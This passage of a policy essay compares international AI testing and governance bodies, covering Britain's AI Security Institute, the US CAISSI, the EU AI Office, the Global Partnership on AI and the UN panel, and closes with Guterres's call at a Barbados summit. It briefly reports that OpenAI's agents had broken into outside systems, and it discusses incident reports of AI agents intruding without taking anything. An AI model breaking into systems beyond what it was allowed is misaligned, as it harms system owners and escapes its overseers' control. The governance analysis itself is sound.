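Britain's AI Security Institute probably has the strongest record of testing. DSIT, the ministry that runs it, says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out, but note that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model.

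The American agency is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the center in law and authorise its funding.

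In June 2026 the department itself used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. The American government evidently has power over developers, but it has not given that power to its testing agency.

The EU AI Office combines expertise with legal authority. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, and the European Commission can fine companies that refuse. But it answers to the EU and has no mandate from other countries.

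The network linking the institutes has narrowed its stated purpose since 2024. The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Dropping "safety" from the name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in it. The narrower title also gives the network less room to advise governments on what to do about a dangerous model.

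### The Global Partnership on AI

An expert body can fail even while governments keep joining it. Canada and France wanted an AI body similar to the UN's scientific panel on climate change. The United States stayed out at first, then joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The first Trump administration disliked the resemblance to the climate panel, so the founders changed the name from International Panel on AI to Global Partnership on AI.

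Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) describes how the partnership then got into trouble. Canada and France set up centres in Montreal and Paris to run the working groups, while the secretariat sat at the OECD. The other members felt that the two founders were in control. They had also joined expecting their contributions to be minimal, voluntary or in kind, and governments find it nearly impossible to fund a centre that belongs to another government. Staff kept leaving because the funding was so uncertain.

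The experts in the Global Partnership on AI expected to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that policy be left to officials and that the experts supply practical tools. The partnership produced few useful recommendations or tools. Meanwhile, the OECD's own staff and experts developed a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking AI incidents.

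The Global Partnership on AI had grown from 15 members to 29 by July 2024, when the OECD announced that the partnership would merge with the OECD's own work on AI. Brookings expected the merger to fix most of the partnership's problems, but it published that view only two months after the announcement, too early to judge the results.

Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. DSIT planned to spend £66 million on Britain's institute in 2025/26, more than ten times that annual amount.

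The UN panel has avoided the partnership's confusion over policy because its resolution rules out prescriptive advice, but the panel's funding looks just as insecure as the partnership's. Governments told the UN to support the panel "within existing resources". In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist asked António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, how an organisation with no money could do that. Guterres expected to find other funding. The donors so far include Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but Tucker and colleagues could not find the amounts. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's mandate in 2027, so it cannot count on the five secure years that Brookings recommends.

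### How staff could gain a larger role

Agreeing on test methods is the most promising technical route, because the method can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task in a hacking test, and each attempt is independent. It will score about 20 percent if testers allow one attempt per task and about 67 percent if they allow five, since the chance of failing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If a law restricts models that score above 50 percent, the officials who choose the number of attempts in effect decide which models it covers.

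The network completed its first guidance on such questions in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance explains how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. The guidance is voluntary and aimed at outside evaluators, but a government could write its methods into a law or contract, as the World Bank writes its environmental policies into loan agreements.

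Incident reporting offers a similar opportunity. Whoever writes the reporting form decides whether to count near misses, or cases where an AI agent breaks into a system but takes nothing. The OECD has been working on a common definition of an incident. The EU already requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A form that many governments use voluntarily could later become the text of a treaty, as the IAEA's guidelines on nuclear accidents did after Chernobyl.

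Helping individual countries would give UN staff more contacts and probably more political support. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion on AI. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network has 27 training centres in five regions, and that Guterres has proposed a global fund. Such help makes a body stronger only if countries accept new duties in return, as they did on ozone.

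The fourth route is to draft a text that a later summit adopts. The OECD has done this once, when the G20 based its AI principles on the OECD's 2019 principles. These principles were voluntary, and a summit can adopt broad principles more easily than a rule that would delay a company's next model.

In 2027, the two co-chairs of the next Global Dialogue have to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. UN staff may well help write these, though they will not control the result, because the General Assembly president will appoint the co-chairs. This gives the UN an opportunity, since a complete text can help when governments are stuck, as Arthur Dunkel's draft did in the GATT trade talks.

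The British institute's draft standards may become international standards before any others do. If the G20 adopts them, a national agency will have supplied the text, as national experts did for the rules on bank capital and money laundering.

### Obstacles to a larger role

Companies know more about their models than any government does, and they pay better. Britain's institute has still hired over 100 technical staff on salaries below the industry's, so lack of access seems to be a more serious problem than pay. A bank supervisor can order a bank to hand over its records, but a British tester who annoys a developer could lose access to its next model. This may make testers reluctant to publish harsh findings, though nobody has shown that it does.

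The UN panel is even more dependent on the companies. Tucker and colleagues argue that its report relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Companies also write some of the AI tests. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published a test of chemistry risks that it had made with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

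New AI models can appear several times a year, which makes slow expert assessments much less useful. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment. The AI panel finished its preliminary report in four months, partly because governments do not approve the text. Oweke warns that the climate panel's slower process also allows a more thorough review.

Test methods should stay useful longer than test results, but they can also become outdated. The network plans to pay particular attention to AI agents in its next guidance, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside systems before the network finished its first guidance.

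Secrecy creates a different difficulty, because it prevents the kind of public pressure that published reviews put on governments to correct their banking and money-laundering rules. CAISSI has stopped publishing, and in September CBS News reported that the White House was still withholding its testing framework. Some secrecy is sensible. Canada's institute favours maximum openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. The IAEA has long handled a similar problem by keeping inspection details confidential and publishing its conclusions, so secrecy need not prevent a body from becoming stronger.

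Objections from governments are harder to overcome. The American delegate called the UN panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote went ahead anyway, which shows that the United States cannot stop other countries from creating an advisory body. But a body that tests unreleased models would need the cooperation of American companies, and probably of the US government.

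UN staff also have little existing law to build on. The IAEA's staff could base part of Programme 93+2 on inspection agreements that governments had already signed, but the UN has no such agreements covering AI developers.

### The call from Barbados

On 23 November 2026 Guterres tried to widen the UN's role at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, which the UN organised with Barbados. He asked member states to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) says it would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries to implement the measures. Guterres wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for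 more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

This goes well beyond the UN's current mandate. The panel cannot prescribe policy, the Global Dialogue is not a regulator, and neither can oversee a model. Guterres argued the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. But a secretary-general can only propose a framework. Member states would have to agree to negotiate it, and a treaty would bind only those that joined. The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, calls for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

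Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal or drop it. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That is a list of topics, whereas Mostafa Tolba had compromise texts and American pressure to help him on ozone.

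President Macron of France, speaking to the summit by video, went further. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris call for AI security before they could enter a market. Only governments can restrict market access in this way.

The one-year deadline fits the UN calendar. The General Assembly session that opens in September 2027 will review the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology and can decide whether to continue the panel and the Global Dialogue. Governments could use the review to give the UN a mandate for common tests or incident reports, or they could leave that work to the G20, whose leaders meet in Manchester four days after the deadline.
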